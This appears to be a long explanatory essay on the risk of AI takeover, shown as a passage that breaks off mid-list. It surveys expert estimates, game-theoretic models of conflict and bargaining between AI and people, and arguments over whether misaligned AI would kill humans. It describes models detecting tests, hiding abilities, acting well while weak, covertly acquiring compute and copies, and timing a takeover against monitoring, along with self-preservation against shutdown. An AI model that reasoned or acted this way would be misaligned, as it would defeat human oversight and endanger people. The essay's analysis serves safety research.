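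Some of the characters a model picks up could be dangerous. A model might conclude that it is in a video game where the goal is to defeat all the other players, or that humanity deserves to die for its treatment of animals. It could then do terrible things without having reasoned that power is useful. Amodei therefore rejects the idea that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", but considers it a real risk. This is consistent with his estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome.

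Amodei argues that other AI systems might not keep a misaligned one in check, as some people hope they would. Companies use similar training methods, and most systems may come from a few underlying models, so they could all fail in the same way. This is a better reason to expect many machines to go wrong together than the loyalty that unites them in films. They could still work against each other, because having the same fault would not necessarily give them a common plan.

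He also does not think companies can rely on testing models before release. Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes recognise that it was being tested. In another experiment, researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it treated the situation as real, and it behaved worse. A model that does well in tests may therefore behave worse in use.

Amodei says the odds of overcoming the risks are good if people act carefully. He wants companies to train models on written principles, examine what happens inside them, monitor them in use and publish the problems they find. He also wants laws that require transparency, with stricter rules if stronger evidence of danger appears. His company, Anthropic, profits from building AI, so this moderate view suits its business, but it has evidence about its own models that outsiders lack.

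### What "speculative" can mean

People who call an AI takeover speculative may mean that it has no precedent, that nobody can test the claim, or that it is improbable. The first two can be true even if a takeover is quite likely.

In an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on the lack of precedent. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there is no comparable record of machines destroying their makers. A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of cases. Astronomers have never watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they can estimate the chance of one from thousands of smaller impacts and the physics of collisions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that no such theory exists for AI.

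*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that the claim that an AI takeover is nearly certain cannot be tested. Its main target is Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and critics say that the three writers' own work will destroy the world. If someone takes bad behaviour by an AI model as evidence of misalignment, and good behaviour as evidence that the model is hiding its misalignment, no observation could count against the theory. This is a serious problem for a claim of near-certainty, but parts of the argument can still be tested. Researchers can check whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, or whether it keeps pursuing the same unintended aim in different tasks. They cannot safely check what a superintelligence would do with a real chance of taking over.

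Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book, argues that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that the book offers only a chain of thought experiments. This treats disaster as improbable until someone proves otherwise. Yann LeCun also thinks disaster is improbable. He told Axios that any figure for its probability is a wild guess, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". A defender of the book could reply that building machines cleverer than people would be extraordinary too, so anyone who says it will be safe also needs strong evidence.

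Amodei objects that the argument for inevitability is unproven, which is different from calling the danger improbable. The difference matters for policy because governments can reasonably spend little on a danger they have good reason to think is tiny, but if nobody knows how large it is, they should find out first.

### What experts estimate

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts leads the largest survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, whose 2,778 participants had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys both AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events such as elections and wars. In late 2022 it held a months-long tournament in which the two groups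 tried to persuade each other. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026.

| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | A different group of the same researchers | The same, because people cannot control AI | 10% |
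| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | AI experts | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts | By 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

None of these questions is simply about a takeover. The 2026 question covers a disease that terrorists engineered with the help of an obedient AI, but not a takeover in which nobody dies. The first AI Impacts question covers both. The figures therefore cannot show whether expert opinion changed between 2022 and 2026.

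The 2026 estimates depend heavily on the pace of progress. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it equals or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Respondents to the same survey also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put this at 62 per cent and the median superforecaster at 70 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the public. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. An expert who thinks a global catastrophe is unlikely can therefore still think a serious AI accident is likely.

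Individual estimates vary even more. According to Axios, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99 per cent, and Elon Musk at about 20 per cent. In September 2026 several Anthropic researchers said publicly that AI might kill off humanity within the next decade. One of them, Jacob Coxon, wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger", though Axios gives no probability from him. Researchers inside a leading company may know things that outsiders do not, so their alarm deserves attention, but without a figure or a detailed argument it does not establish how large the risk is.

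### Why the estimates are weak evidence

The AI Impacts answers are a reason to be cautious about such numbers. Extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way. Yet the researchers who answered the question about losing control gave a median twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but the most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

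Forecasters usually earn trust through their record, but Narayanan and Kapoor show why this does not work for very rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of everything, but one never reports a probability below 1 per cent. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure which was better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every small risk and still have an excellent record.

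The people who answer these surveys may also be unrepresentative. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many researchers enter AI because they already believe it will transform the world, and that worry about AI draws people into forecasting. Carlsmith describes a similar selection effect in his own circle, since the people he talks to most about the risk mostly worry about it. The bias could also run the other way, because people whose careers depend on AI have a reason to think it safe. AI Impacts says that misunderstandings have led critics to underestimate how sound its survey methods are. Even a perfectly representative sample would show only what researchers believe.

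Discussion does not seem to make the estimates converge. Few people changed their minds in the 2022 tournament, even though they argued for months and were offered money to persuade others. At the end, a quarter of the AI experts still put the risk of extinction at 12 per cent or more, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1 per cent or less.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available, but recommends that policymakers also use methods that do not require a probability. For example, they could ask which precautions would be worthwhile under both a high and a low estimate. Low estimates warrant as much caution as high ones, because even an excellent record of forecasting elections gives little reason to trust a superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 per cent.

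## Whether a conflict between AI and people would turn violent

A misaligned AI system might seek power that people refuse to give up, but the two sides would not have to fight over it. Countries settle most of their disputes peacefully because wars are expensive. Political scientists have studied why some disputes end in fighting anyway, and a few researchers have applied the resulting theories to AI.

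### Why war is a puzzle

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that, whatever the result of a war, both sides would have done better to agree on that result beforehand and avoid the destruction. An explanation of a war therefore has to say why the two sides could not find a deal that both preferred to fighting, as well as why a country expected to gain from the war.

In Fearon's model, war is a lottery in which both sides lose something by fighting, whoever wins. Suppose AI systems and people are in dispute over the world's computing capacity, which is worth 100 to whoever has all of it. If they fight, the AI side has a 60 per cent chance of winning everything, and each side loses 10 from the fighting itself.

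- For the AI side, fighting is worth 60 per cent of 100, minus 10, which is 50. It will reject any share below 50.
- For people, fighting is worth 40 per cent of 100, minus 10, which is 30. They will reject any deal that leaves them less than 30, so they will concede at most 70.

Both sides therefore prefer any AI share between 50 and 70 to a war. These possible deals form the bargaining range. If the AI side has a *p* percent chance of winning, the range runs from *p* minus the AI side's losses from fighting to *p* plus the human side's losses. Its width is the sum of the two sides' losses, so the more destructive a war would be, the more room there is for a deal.

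A deal in this range may still be bad for people. If the AI side's chance of winning were 90 per cent, the range would run from 80 to 100, and people would keep at most 20.

Fearon assumes that the two sides can divide the prize. He thinks few disputes are truly all-or-nothing, and mentions that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But Baliga and Sjöström (2024) point out in *Causes of War* that the loser of a coin toss may not respect the result.

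He also assumes that neither side likes to gamble with everything it has. That is probably true of most governments but might not be true of an AI system. Some goals can be achieved only with nearly the whole prize. Suppose half of the computing capacity would be worth only a quarter as much to the AI side as all of it, and a share of 70 would be worth 49. Fighting is worth 50 to the AI side, so it would reject 70, which is the most people will concede. The two sides would then fight even though they agreed about the odds. A system with a modest goal would dislike such a gamble, because a small share would give it most of what it wanted.

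### Disagreement about who would win

The bargaining range can also vanish when the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If the AI side thinks its chance of winning is 80 per cent, it will demand at least 70. If people think the AI side's chance is only 40 per cent, they expect to get 50 by fighting, so they will concede at most 50, which is less than the AI side would accept.

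The deal fails here because the two estimates differ by 40 points, while the combined losses from fighting are only 20. If each side's losses were 25, the AI side would accept as little as 55 and people would concede up to 65, so they could still settle.

Fearon does not think disagreement alone explains a war between rational opponents, since they could compare what they know. But each has a reason to lie, because the side that seems stronger gets better terms. Baliga and Sjöström explain that if the sides are unsure only about how much the other minds fighting, a mediator can propose shares in proportion to military strength and both will accept. If they are unsure about each other's strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong side will fight unless it gets a larger share, but if claiming to be strong were enough to get one, every weak side would make the claim, and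 only a risk of war discourages them from bluffing.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that these problems would be unusually bad between people and AI systems of roughly human ability. An AI system's score on a multiple-choice test is very little guide to who would win a war. The two sides have never fought, and much of the conflict might take place on computer networks, where there is little history to learn from. Biological weapons would not harm software. Developers also cannot fully explain how their systems reach decisions, and a system may act differently in a new situation.

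Uncertainty about who would win would not matter if both sides estimated the same odds. Goldstein expects them to disagree because they might analyse the same evidence differently, and because people are likely to be overconfident. Someone who thinks AI can only ever be a tool will put humanity's chance of victory at 100 per cent and see no reason to negotiate.

He may underrate how much people could learn before a conflict. A developer can copy an AI system and put it through something like a thousand practice battles, which a general cannot do with a foreign army. But these tests are informative only if the system does its best. A system that expected a conflict might hide its abilities, and Anthropic has found that one of its models could sometimes recognise a test.

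### Deals that nobody can rely on

Two sides that agree about the odds can still end up fighting if one of them is becoming stronger. Suppose people and AI systems both want a prize worth 100 a year for two years. Whoever wins a war this year keeps the prize for both years, and each side loses 10 by fighting. People have a 70 per cent chance of winning now, so fighting is worth 130 to them (70 per cent of 200, minus 10). By next year, AI systems will have improved so much that people's chance will be only 10 per cent. The AI side could then get 80 by fighting (90 per cent of 100, minus 10), so it would leave people at most 20. Even if people kept the whole prize this year, waiting would give them no more than 120, so they do better to attack now.

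A binding promise would prevent this war. The AI side could offer people all 100 this year and 40 next year. People would get 140 instead of the 130 they can expect from a war now, and the AI side would get 60 instead of 50. But the AI side could get 80 by fighting next year, so it would have a good reason to break its promise, and people know this.

The deal fails because the change is so fast. If people's chance of winning fell only to 50 per cent, fighting next year would still be worth 40 to them. They could then count on at least 40 next year, so they would have no reason to attack as long as they kept this year's 100. Powell (2006) similarly finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down.

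Goldstein expects AI to shift the balance of power rapidly. Developers improve their systems by using more data and computing power, some abilities have appeared suddenly as systems grew, and AI systems may increasingly improve one another. He compares this to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from becoming more powerful. In a war of this kind, people would strike first, the reverse of the usual robot rebellion story.

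Some deals would themselves change the balance of power. An AI system would become weaker if it accepted an off switch and stronger if people let it improve itself. Goldstein thinks there is no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right to it would shift some power. But a small shift is less dangerous than a large one. Baliga and Sjöström describe a similar problem in civil wars, where paying off rebels makes them richer and so more of a threat. If the rebels' power grows smoothly with their wealth, a series of short-term deals may still keep the peace. People might likewise allow an AI system small improvements and check the results each time, as long as improvement did not come in sudden jumps.

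### Fear of being attacked

The war in the last example was preventive, because people wanted to stop a future shift in power. A pre-emptive war begins when one side expects an immediate attack and wants to strike first. Baliga and Sjöström show how this can happen between opponents who would both prefer peace, if neither can be sure of the other's intentions and striking first brings an advantage.

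Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most writers on AI risk worry that an AI system will do harm while carrying out its assigned task, and neglect the possibility that it might come to see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. Attempts to keep it under control could then cause the disaster they were supposed to prevent. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day*, Skynet attacks for much the same reason.

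Totschnig's warning is a reason to control AI carefully, but not a good reason to give up control. An AI system that people cannot correct is also dangerous, and its aims could conflict with theirs even if it did not feel threatened at all.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models the problem as a game in which people and AI systems each choose to attack or ignore the other. "Attack" includes switching off or retraining an AI system, as well as anything an AI system might do to stop people from pursuing their goals. The table lists the payoff to people first and to the AI side second.

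| | AI side attacks | AI side ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **People ignore the AI side** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If the AI side attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI side does not attack, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. Attacking is better for people in both cases, and the same is true for the AI side. So, as in any prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other.

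Salib and Goldstein think AI companies would have strong reasons to attack in this sense. A company would want to replace a system that shares 40 per cent of its goals with one that shares 80 per cent. The company gets the benefit, while everyone else shares the risk that the old system will fight back.

The outcome depends on the assumption that a side gains more by attacking a peaceful opponent than by keeping the peace. If a successful attack were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, because the winner lost a valuable partner, each side would prefer peace as long as it trusted the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs are possible and say they chose the hardest case. Their model is therefore more useful for understanding what could cause a war than for estimating how likely one is.

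### Giving AI systems something to lose

As a solution, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. They argue that a system that already expects people to shut it down has nothing to lose, so the threat of punishment cannot deter it. They do not base the proposal on the idea that AI systems can suffer.

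A law against shutting AI systems down would not be enough, in their view, because people could repeal it at any time. Any gain it gave AI systems would also be an equal loss to people, whereas trade can benefit both. An AI system might supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing time to use on its own goals. Nobody would be left to enforce a contract not to destroy humanity if it were broken, but billions of small contracts would make peace more valuable than victory. Once AI systems had wealth, courts could also punish them for fraud or violence by taking some of it away.

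One objection is that trade would make AI systems richer and therefore more powerful. Salib and Goldstein think the incentive to keep trading would outweigh this danger. They also argue that people could have something to sell even if AI systems were better at every task, because an AI system's time might be too valuable to spend on the less important ones. But if AI systems grew quickly enough, they could stop needing the trade. Salib and Goldstein accept that their model does not cover systems powerful enough to defeat humanity reliably.

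Goldstein's own paper proposes a wider set of remedies:

- **Better information.** Developers would measure the abilities that matter in a conflict, study how systems work internally and run war games.
- **Slower change.** Governments would cap the growth of AI abilities and stop AI systems from improving one another.
- **Clearer limits in war.** People would separate civilian from military AI, and perhaps give AI systems a territory such as Antarctica.
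- **Political rights.** AI systems would become citizens of democracies or have a democratic state of their own, since democracies rarely fight each other.

The proposal about territory addresses a serious problem. Goldstein fears that a war with AI would be hard to keep small. Human armies limit their wars by observing boundaries that both sides recognise, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Each side has a reason to spare the other's cities and civilians because it has its own. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

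Several of these remedies carry their own risks. A territory would give AI systems a base, and votes would give them power over people. Better measurement and slower growth seem much safer to try first, because they would be useful even if AI systems never wanted to fight.

### Whether AI systems would form one side

All these models treat "the AI side" as a single player, as stories of robot rebellion do. Salib and Goldstein think this assumption may be realistic if the first very capable system consists of millions of copies with the same goal. Such a system might also discourage investment in rivals.

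Goldstein describes how AI systems with different goals could learn to act together. They might begin by striking at companies that use AI workers, then pool their money for shared projects, and later pay for a police force. He adds that they would not need a government to start a war, since small groups could fight as guerrillas.

Each of those steps would be visible, which would give people time to respond. Coordination is also difficult, even when everyone would benefit from it. Goldstein borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which twenty people confront a man with six bullets. Together they could overpower him, but nobody wants to go first. Goldstein therefore suggests building AI systems in many different ways to make it harder for them to cooperate.

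### The case for peaceful competition

Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argues that misaligned AI systems would usually do better by obeying the law than by trying to take over the world. Attempting a takeover is risky for a system unless it is stronger than all people and other AI systems combined. If AI improves gradually, there may be a long period when no system is that strong. During that time, a system could get rich by selling its work.

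He also thinks AI systems would have reasons to protect human property. Well-run countries do not confiscate the savings of everyone over eighty, partly because younger people would wonder whether they were next. An AI system that expects newer models to overtake it has the same reason to want secure property rights. If people became weak, they would stop being a threat, so AI systems would have less reason to attack them.

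Critics reply that a misaligned system might obey the law only until it could safely break it. If AI systems could defeat people by acting together, they could divide everything among themselves instead of leaving people a share. Powerful groups have also often taken land from weaker ones, even when divided among themselves.

In the bargaining model, Barnett's argument stops working when the AI side is much stronger. Suppose it has a 99 per cent chance of winning and a war would cost it only 1 of the 100 at stake. It will demand at least 98. People would still prefer a deal to a war, but they could keep at most 2. As the AI side's advantage grows, the most that people can bargain for shrinks towards nothing. Their safety would then depend on whether AI systems cared about them or still needed a legal system that protected them.

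Barnett's argument is stronger against violence than against a loss of control. He accepts that AI systems might become far richer than people without breaking any laws. He also worries about wars between AI systems, which could kill many people even if nobody was fighting humanity.

### Losing control without a war

Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes two ways people could lose control without an army of robots. In one, AI becomes very good at achieving goals that people can measure. A police force that wants fewer reported crimes might get them because victims stop reporting, and a company might report higher profits while its owners understand less and less about what it does. The figures look good for years. By the time people notice they are not getting what they wanted, AI systems run so much of society that people can no longer change its direction.

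In Christiano's other scenario, some systems learn in training that gaining influence leads to success. They behave well while they are weak because good behavior gets them more responsibility. Then a war or a natural disaster strains society, and some of these systems stop cooperating. Their failures cause further failures, and people cannot restore order because they depend on the same systems to do so. The collapse could be sudden and violent, but it would come after the systems had behaved well for years.

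The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* could go roughly like this:

1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper. Wages become a smaller part of the economy, so businesses have less reason to make what ordinary people want.
2. Governments use AI for administration and policing, and collect their taxes from AI companies. They no longer have to worry much about strikes, or about soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd.
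3. AI produces more of the news, entertainment and companionship that people consume. Ideas can then spread widely without being good for the people who adopt them.
4. These changes reinforce one another. Rich companies lobby for weaker rules, and the media that people might use to organise against them are run by AI too.
5. People still vote and own things, but their choices have little effect.

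The example of pensioners counts against this account, because rich democracies continue to support them even though they do little paid work. But pensioners can vote, and younger people expect to be old one day. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such protections would weaken if the state stopped depending on people of any age. The early steps would be public and reversible, so this route depends on people failing to act for many years. Competition between companies and countries could make that failure fairly likely.

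A covert takeover lies between these processes and a war. A system might rent computers under false names, spread copies of itself and pay people without telling them who they worked for. Unlike the systems Kulveit and colleagues describe, it would be taking over deliberately, but it would avoid a confrontation until it was certain to win.

### Why a capable system would not announce itself

Suppose a system has a 20 per cent chance of winning an open conflict today and would have an 80 per cent chance in three years, but would certainly lose if it were discovered before then. If it has an even chance of staying hidden for those three years, waiting gives it a 40 per cent chance of winning, so it should wait. If its chance of staying hidden were only 20 per cent, waiting would give it a 16 per cent chance, and it would do better to act now.

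Good monitoring could therefore provoke an earlier attempt. That would still be better for people, because the attempt would fail 80 per cent of the time instead of 60 per cent. Replacing systems often could have a similar effect, because a system that expects its developers to retire it within months cannot wait three years. It has to act while it is weak or not act at all.

A system that wanted to negotiate would have to reveal that it was misaligned. At present that would be unwise, because its developer could retrain it and no court would enforce a promise not to. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would give such a system less reason to hide if it gave the system a safe way to say what it wanted.

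This reasoning applies only to systems that plan well. A less capable system might overestimate its chances of winning, or threaten someone because it learned to do so from human writing. It could easily behave like a robot in a film, but it would probably lose.

### Revolt, quiet takeover or settlement

Open revolt makes most sense for an AI system that has a real chance of winning but expects people to shut it down soon, cannot hide for much longer and does not trust any deal they might offer. If its chance of winning were much lower, it would have little to gain by fighting, and if that chance were much higher, people might give in without a fight.

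A quiet takeover requires fewer things to go wrong than a violent one. The AI system only has to become more powerful each year while people either fail to notice or keep giving it more responsibility because it is useful. A gradual takeover like this can happen without the system planning it.

A settlement is most likely when the two sides are fairly evenly matched and know it, their relative strength changes slowly, and each side has something to offer the other and can make binding promises. Few of these conditions exist today. AI is improving quickly, its abilities are hard to measure, and an AI system cannot sign a contract. People instead rely on being able to switch AI systems off, which works only while those systems are too weak to prevent it.

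## Whether AIs in power would kill people

If misaligned AI systems did take over, whether anyone survived would depend mainly on what the systems wanted.

Misaligned AIs might kill people to win or keep power. They might also do it as a side effect of industrial growth, as the builders of San Francisco did to the Xerces blue butterfly. Or they might simply want people dead. Only this last motive matches the hatred in science fiction's robot rebellions, although Skynet attacks to save itself, which is closer to killing for power.

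### What an indifferent AI would do

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI indifferent to people would kill all of them. Plants, animals and people contain energy that it could use. The sun contains far more, but the AI could take both. If it captured most of the sun's light, the Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched a living thing.

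Soares also thinks such an AI would see people as a possible source of rivals. Humanity alone might not threaten it, but people who had built one superintelligence could build another. He expects getting rid of them would be easier than watching them forever. A commenter on the article disputed this, arguing that several AI guards for each person would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive.

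A common objection is that people are far more intelligent than cows but have not wiped them out. Soares replies that people still need cows, and that horses are a better comparison. The number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and the rest remain because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that enjoyed having people around would keep them too. But Soares believes that getting an AI to care about people even slightly is almost as hard as giving it the right aims altogether.

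### The price of sparing people

In reply to the article, Paul Christiano said an AI takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but that the chance was "more like a 50% than a 99%". He complained that Soares had not asked how much the AI would gain by killing everyone. He guessed that this would increase its resources by between a billionth and a trillionth.

For an AI, the main drawback of sparing people would be delay. Building factories and power stations as fast as possible would wreck the climate that people need, and Christiano guesses that keeping the planet habitable would slow the AI down by about a month. An AI that wanted as much of the universe as possible would lose a little by starting late, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. But this happens over billions of years, so a month would make almost no difference.

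If keeping people alive would take so small a share of an AI's resources, even a very weak preference could decide what happens. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and would spend more than that on treating fictional characters well. He thinks an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it in many ways. But a weak preference for people to be dead could also be decisive, since satisfying it would take just as few resources.

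Christiano therefore thinks complete indifference is one of the less likely reasons for an AI to kill humanity. He is more worried about wars between AI systems, about weak systems that can only win by killing, and about people obstructing a system's particular aim, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.

Soares agreed that an AI might well care about something similar to people, but said this might not save them. Humans who decided to preserve nature might also redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered, which would make it a different nature. Similarly, an AI that cared about something like humanity might replace people with a version it preferred. Another participant suggested that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of any being it met. It would then leave people alone and have no reason to replace them. Both suggestions are speculative,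 since no such AI exists yet.

Soares's conclusion is narrower than it first appears. He said several times in the discussion that he was describing an AI that did not care at all, and that showing real systems would not care required a separate argument. He also said he had not thought much about whether people might survive in some small corner of the universe, because he was more concerned with who would control the rest. One critic answered that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed, so anyone who predicts near-certain death should have good evidence for it. This seems right, since a person might accept that a takeover would be terrible and still want to know whether it would be fatal.

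### When slight concern is not enough

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt largely agrees with Christiano about how much an AI would give up by keeping people alive. He adds that an AI might spare people because someone else, such as an alien civilisation it expected to meet, would reward it. But he describes several ways people could still die even if the AI had a slight reason to keep them alive.

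The AI might be too impatient to accept a delay for the sake of human survival. A month's delay is trivial to a system that values the distant future as much as the present. But if the AI valued everything 1 per cent less for each month it had to wait, a month's delay would mean losing 1 per cent of what it wanted, and a weak preference for human survival would not outweigh that loss. Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI would also have less reason to attempt a takeover, since takeovers take time, and would be more willing to accept a deal.

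An AI system competing with others could lose much more by protecting people than one without rivals. Suppose two evenly matched systems each double their industry every month, and one of them pauses for a month to protect people. Its share of the total would fall from half to a third, and the larger system might be able to use its advantage to destroy it. Both systems might therefore let people die even if they preferred that people survive, unless they could agree to slow down together. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doubts that such a struggle would last long, because he expects a single system to gain a decisive lead.

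An AI might also want to keep people alive but never get round to it. People and organisations are very bad at doing small tasks that take few resources and are unrelated to their main work, even when they want them done. Greenblatt thinks an AI in charge of a vast industrial expansion might be better at this, so he considers such neglect possible but unlikely.

Even if an AI cared slightly about people and kept them alive for that reason, they might not live well. It could boil the oceans, destroy all other life and keep the survivors in a shelter. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would probably still take less than a billionth of the available resources, but it would take more than keeping only the people alive.

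Slight concern for people would also do little to prevent killing during the takeover itself, because a system that has not yet won may lose everything if it holds back. For this reason, among AIs that have decided to seize power, both Greenblatt and Christiano expect weaker ones to be more dangerous to human life than stronger ones. A system with an overwhelming advantage could let its opponents live with little risk to itself.

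### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI took over, about half of all people would die and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. The table shows how the three causes contribute.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | About 30% of people die on average, including the cases of extinction |
| An active wish to kill people or do something as bad to them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including the cases of extinction |
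| The takeover itself | 5%, if industrial growth does not cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |

The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average, which brings expected deaths across all cases to about half of humanity.

The low figure for an active wish to kill people counts against the rebellion picture. Greenblatt thinks such a wish could arise because people feature heavily in an AI's training, which might give it strong preferences about them in particular. But he suspects that an AI that thought carefully about its aims would usually settle on something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. If he is right, most of the risk of extinction comes from AIs that have no particular wish for people to die.

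His figure for industrial growth depends heavily on how likely the AI is to care slightly about people. He puts that probability at about 85 per cent and the chance that slight concern would fail to save people at about 20 per cent, so it would save them about 70 per cent of the time (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). He then makes small adjustments for the possibility that the AI cares a great deal about people or does not want to expand quickly. One reader of the notes put the probability of slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, in which case it would save people only about 10 per cent of the time.

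The reader argued that it would be very hard to train an AI to care about real people instead of a crude imitation of them. Developers who could do that would probably have prevented the takeover too. This is a good reason to expect less kindness from an AI that has taken over than from AI systems in general. But an AI could care somewhat about people and much more about something else, as many human conquerors did. Such an AI could take power without wanting anyone dead.

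Greenblatt calls his work "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, so the numbers are rough guesses. A participant in the discussion of Soares's article first put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people at 50 per cent, then at about a third, and later at perhaps 20 per cent, without any new experimental evidence. The estimates also depend on what counts as death or extinction. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI changes them against their will into someone completely different, and he counts a slow extinction if it happens within 300 years. He does not think people should act very differently if the expected share of deaths is 90 per cent rather than 25 per cent, because they would lose control of their future either way.

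### Whether a takeover would leave many survivors

John Clark Levin, another writer on AI, thinks the expected share of people who would die after an AI takeover is about 89 per cent. He expects AI to kill either almost nobody or almost everybody. Across all futures, including those without a takeover, he gives a 63 per cent chance that a superintelligence kills fewer than 1 per cent of people, a 29 per cent chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a few people in something like a zoo, and an 8 per cent chance of anything in between.

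Levin's main argument is that people would fight back. If the oceans were about to boil, they would resist desperately, and they would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to kill those who remained. He also compares humanity's defences to hospitals in a pandemic, which keep deaths low until they are overwhelmed. Deaths then rise very quickly.

He adds that partial extermination is an unlikely outcome. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Only a small minority kill, say, a third or half of the passengers, because few combinations of speed and angle produce that result. Similarly, an AI powerful enough to kill four billion people could probably kill eight billion.

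The comparison with airliners is weak because a plane's passengers all crash together, while people are spread across the world. The Black Death killed a large share of Europe's population, but many people survived. The argument about resistance is better, but it depends on people knowing what was happening and still being able to stop it. An AI that had already disarmed people might see no need to kill those still alive.

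Greenblatt's estimate of 50 per cent is an average, so it does not necessarily mean that half of humanity would survive. An even chance of everyone dying or nobody dying would give the same figure. The two men disagree mainly about how often a takeover would kill almost everyone.

Levin also doubts that the AI would calculate so carefully. He says that when present systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a confused or malicious character, and he thinks more powerful ones might do the same. A system in that state might kill everyone even if it gained nothing. The point that an AI would give up little by sparing people would then be less reassuring than Christiano and Greenblatt suggest, and hostility copied from human writing would matter more.

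### Defeating people without a body

An AI would also need the ability to kill everyone. Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat people even without bodies. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can reach the Earth only through the internet. They could make money, persuade or pay people on Earth to help them, and operate machines from a distance.

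Karnofsky doesn't assume that each AI would be cleverer than a person. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that had just trained the first AI able to do a person's work could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year, more than a thousand times the number of workers at Google. The number of copies comes from a forecast of computing costs, and Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that they would work together against people.

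Karnofsky accepts that switching off the computers would make things harder for the AI systems, but he thinks there would be so many of them that they would probably find somewhere safe to run, perhaps on property officially owned by a human ally. He also does not expect rival companies' systems to keep one another in check if they all had reasons to cooperate against humanity.

His argument is more convincing about defeat than about extinction. AI systems that relied on people to run power stations and make computer chips would destroy themselves if they killed everyone. Until robots could do all of that work, including building and repairing more robots, even a system that cared nothing for people would have a strong reason to keep many of them alive. Greenblatt notes that killing fewer people might also help an AI keep its human allies while it still needed them.

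### How hard extinction would be

The most detailed study of whether AI could kill everyone comes from RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team of three asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread.

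The team examined three dangers that people often consider capable of causing extinction:

- **Nuclear war** would be a catastrophe, but would probably leave survivors who could rebuild the population.
- **Pandemics** could plausibly cause extinction, although the AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
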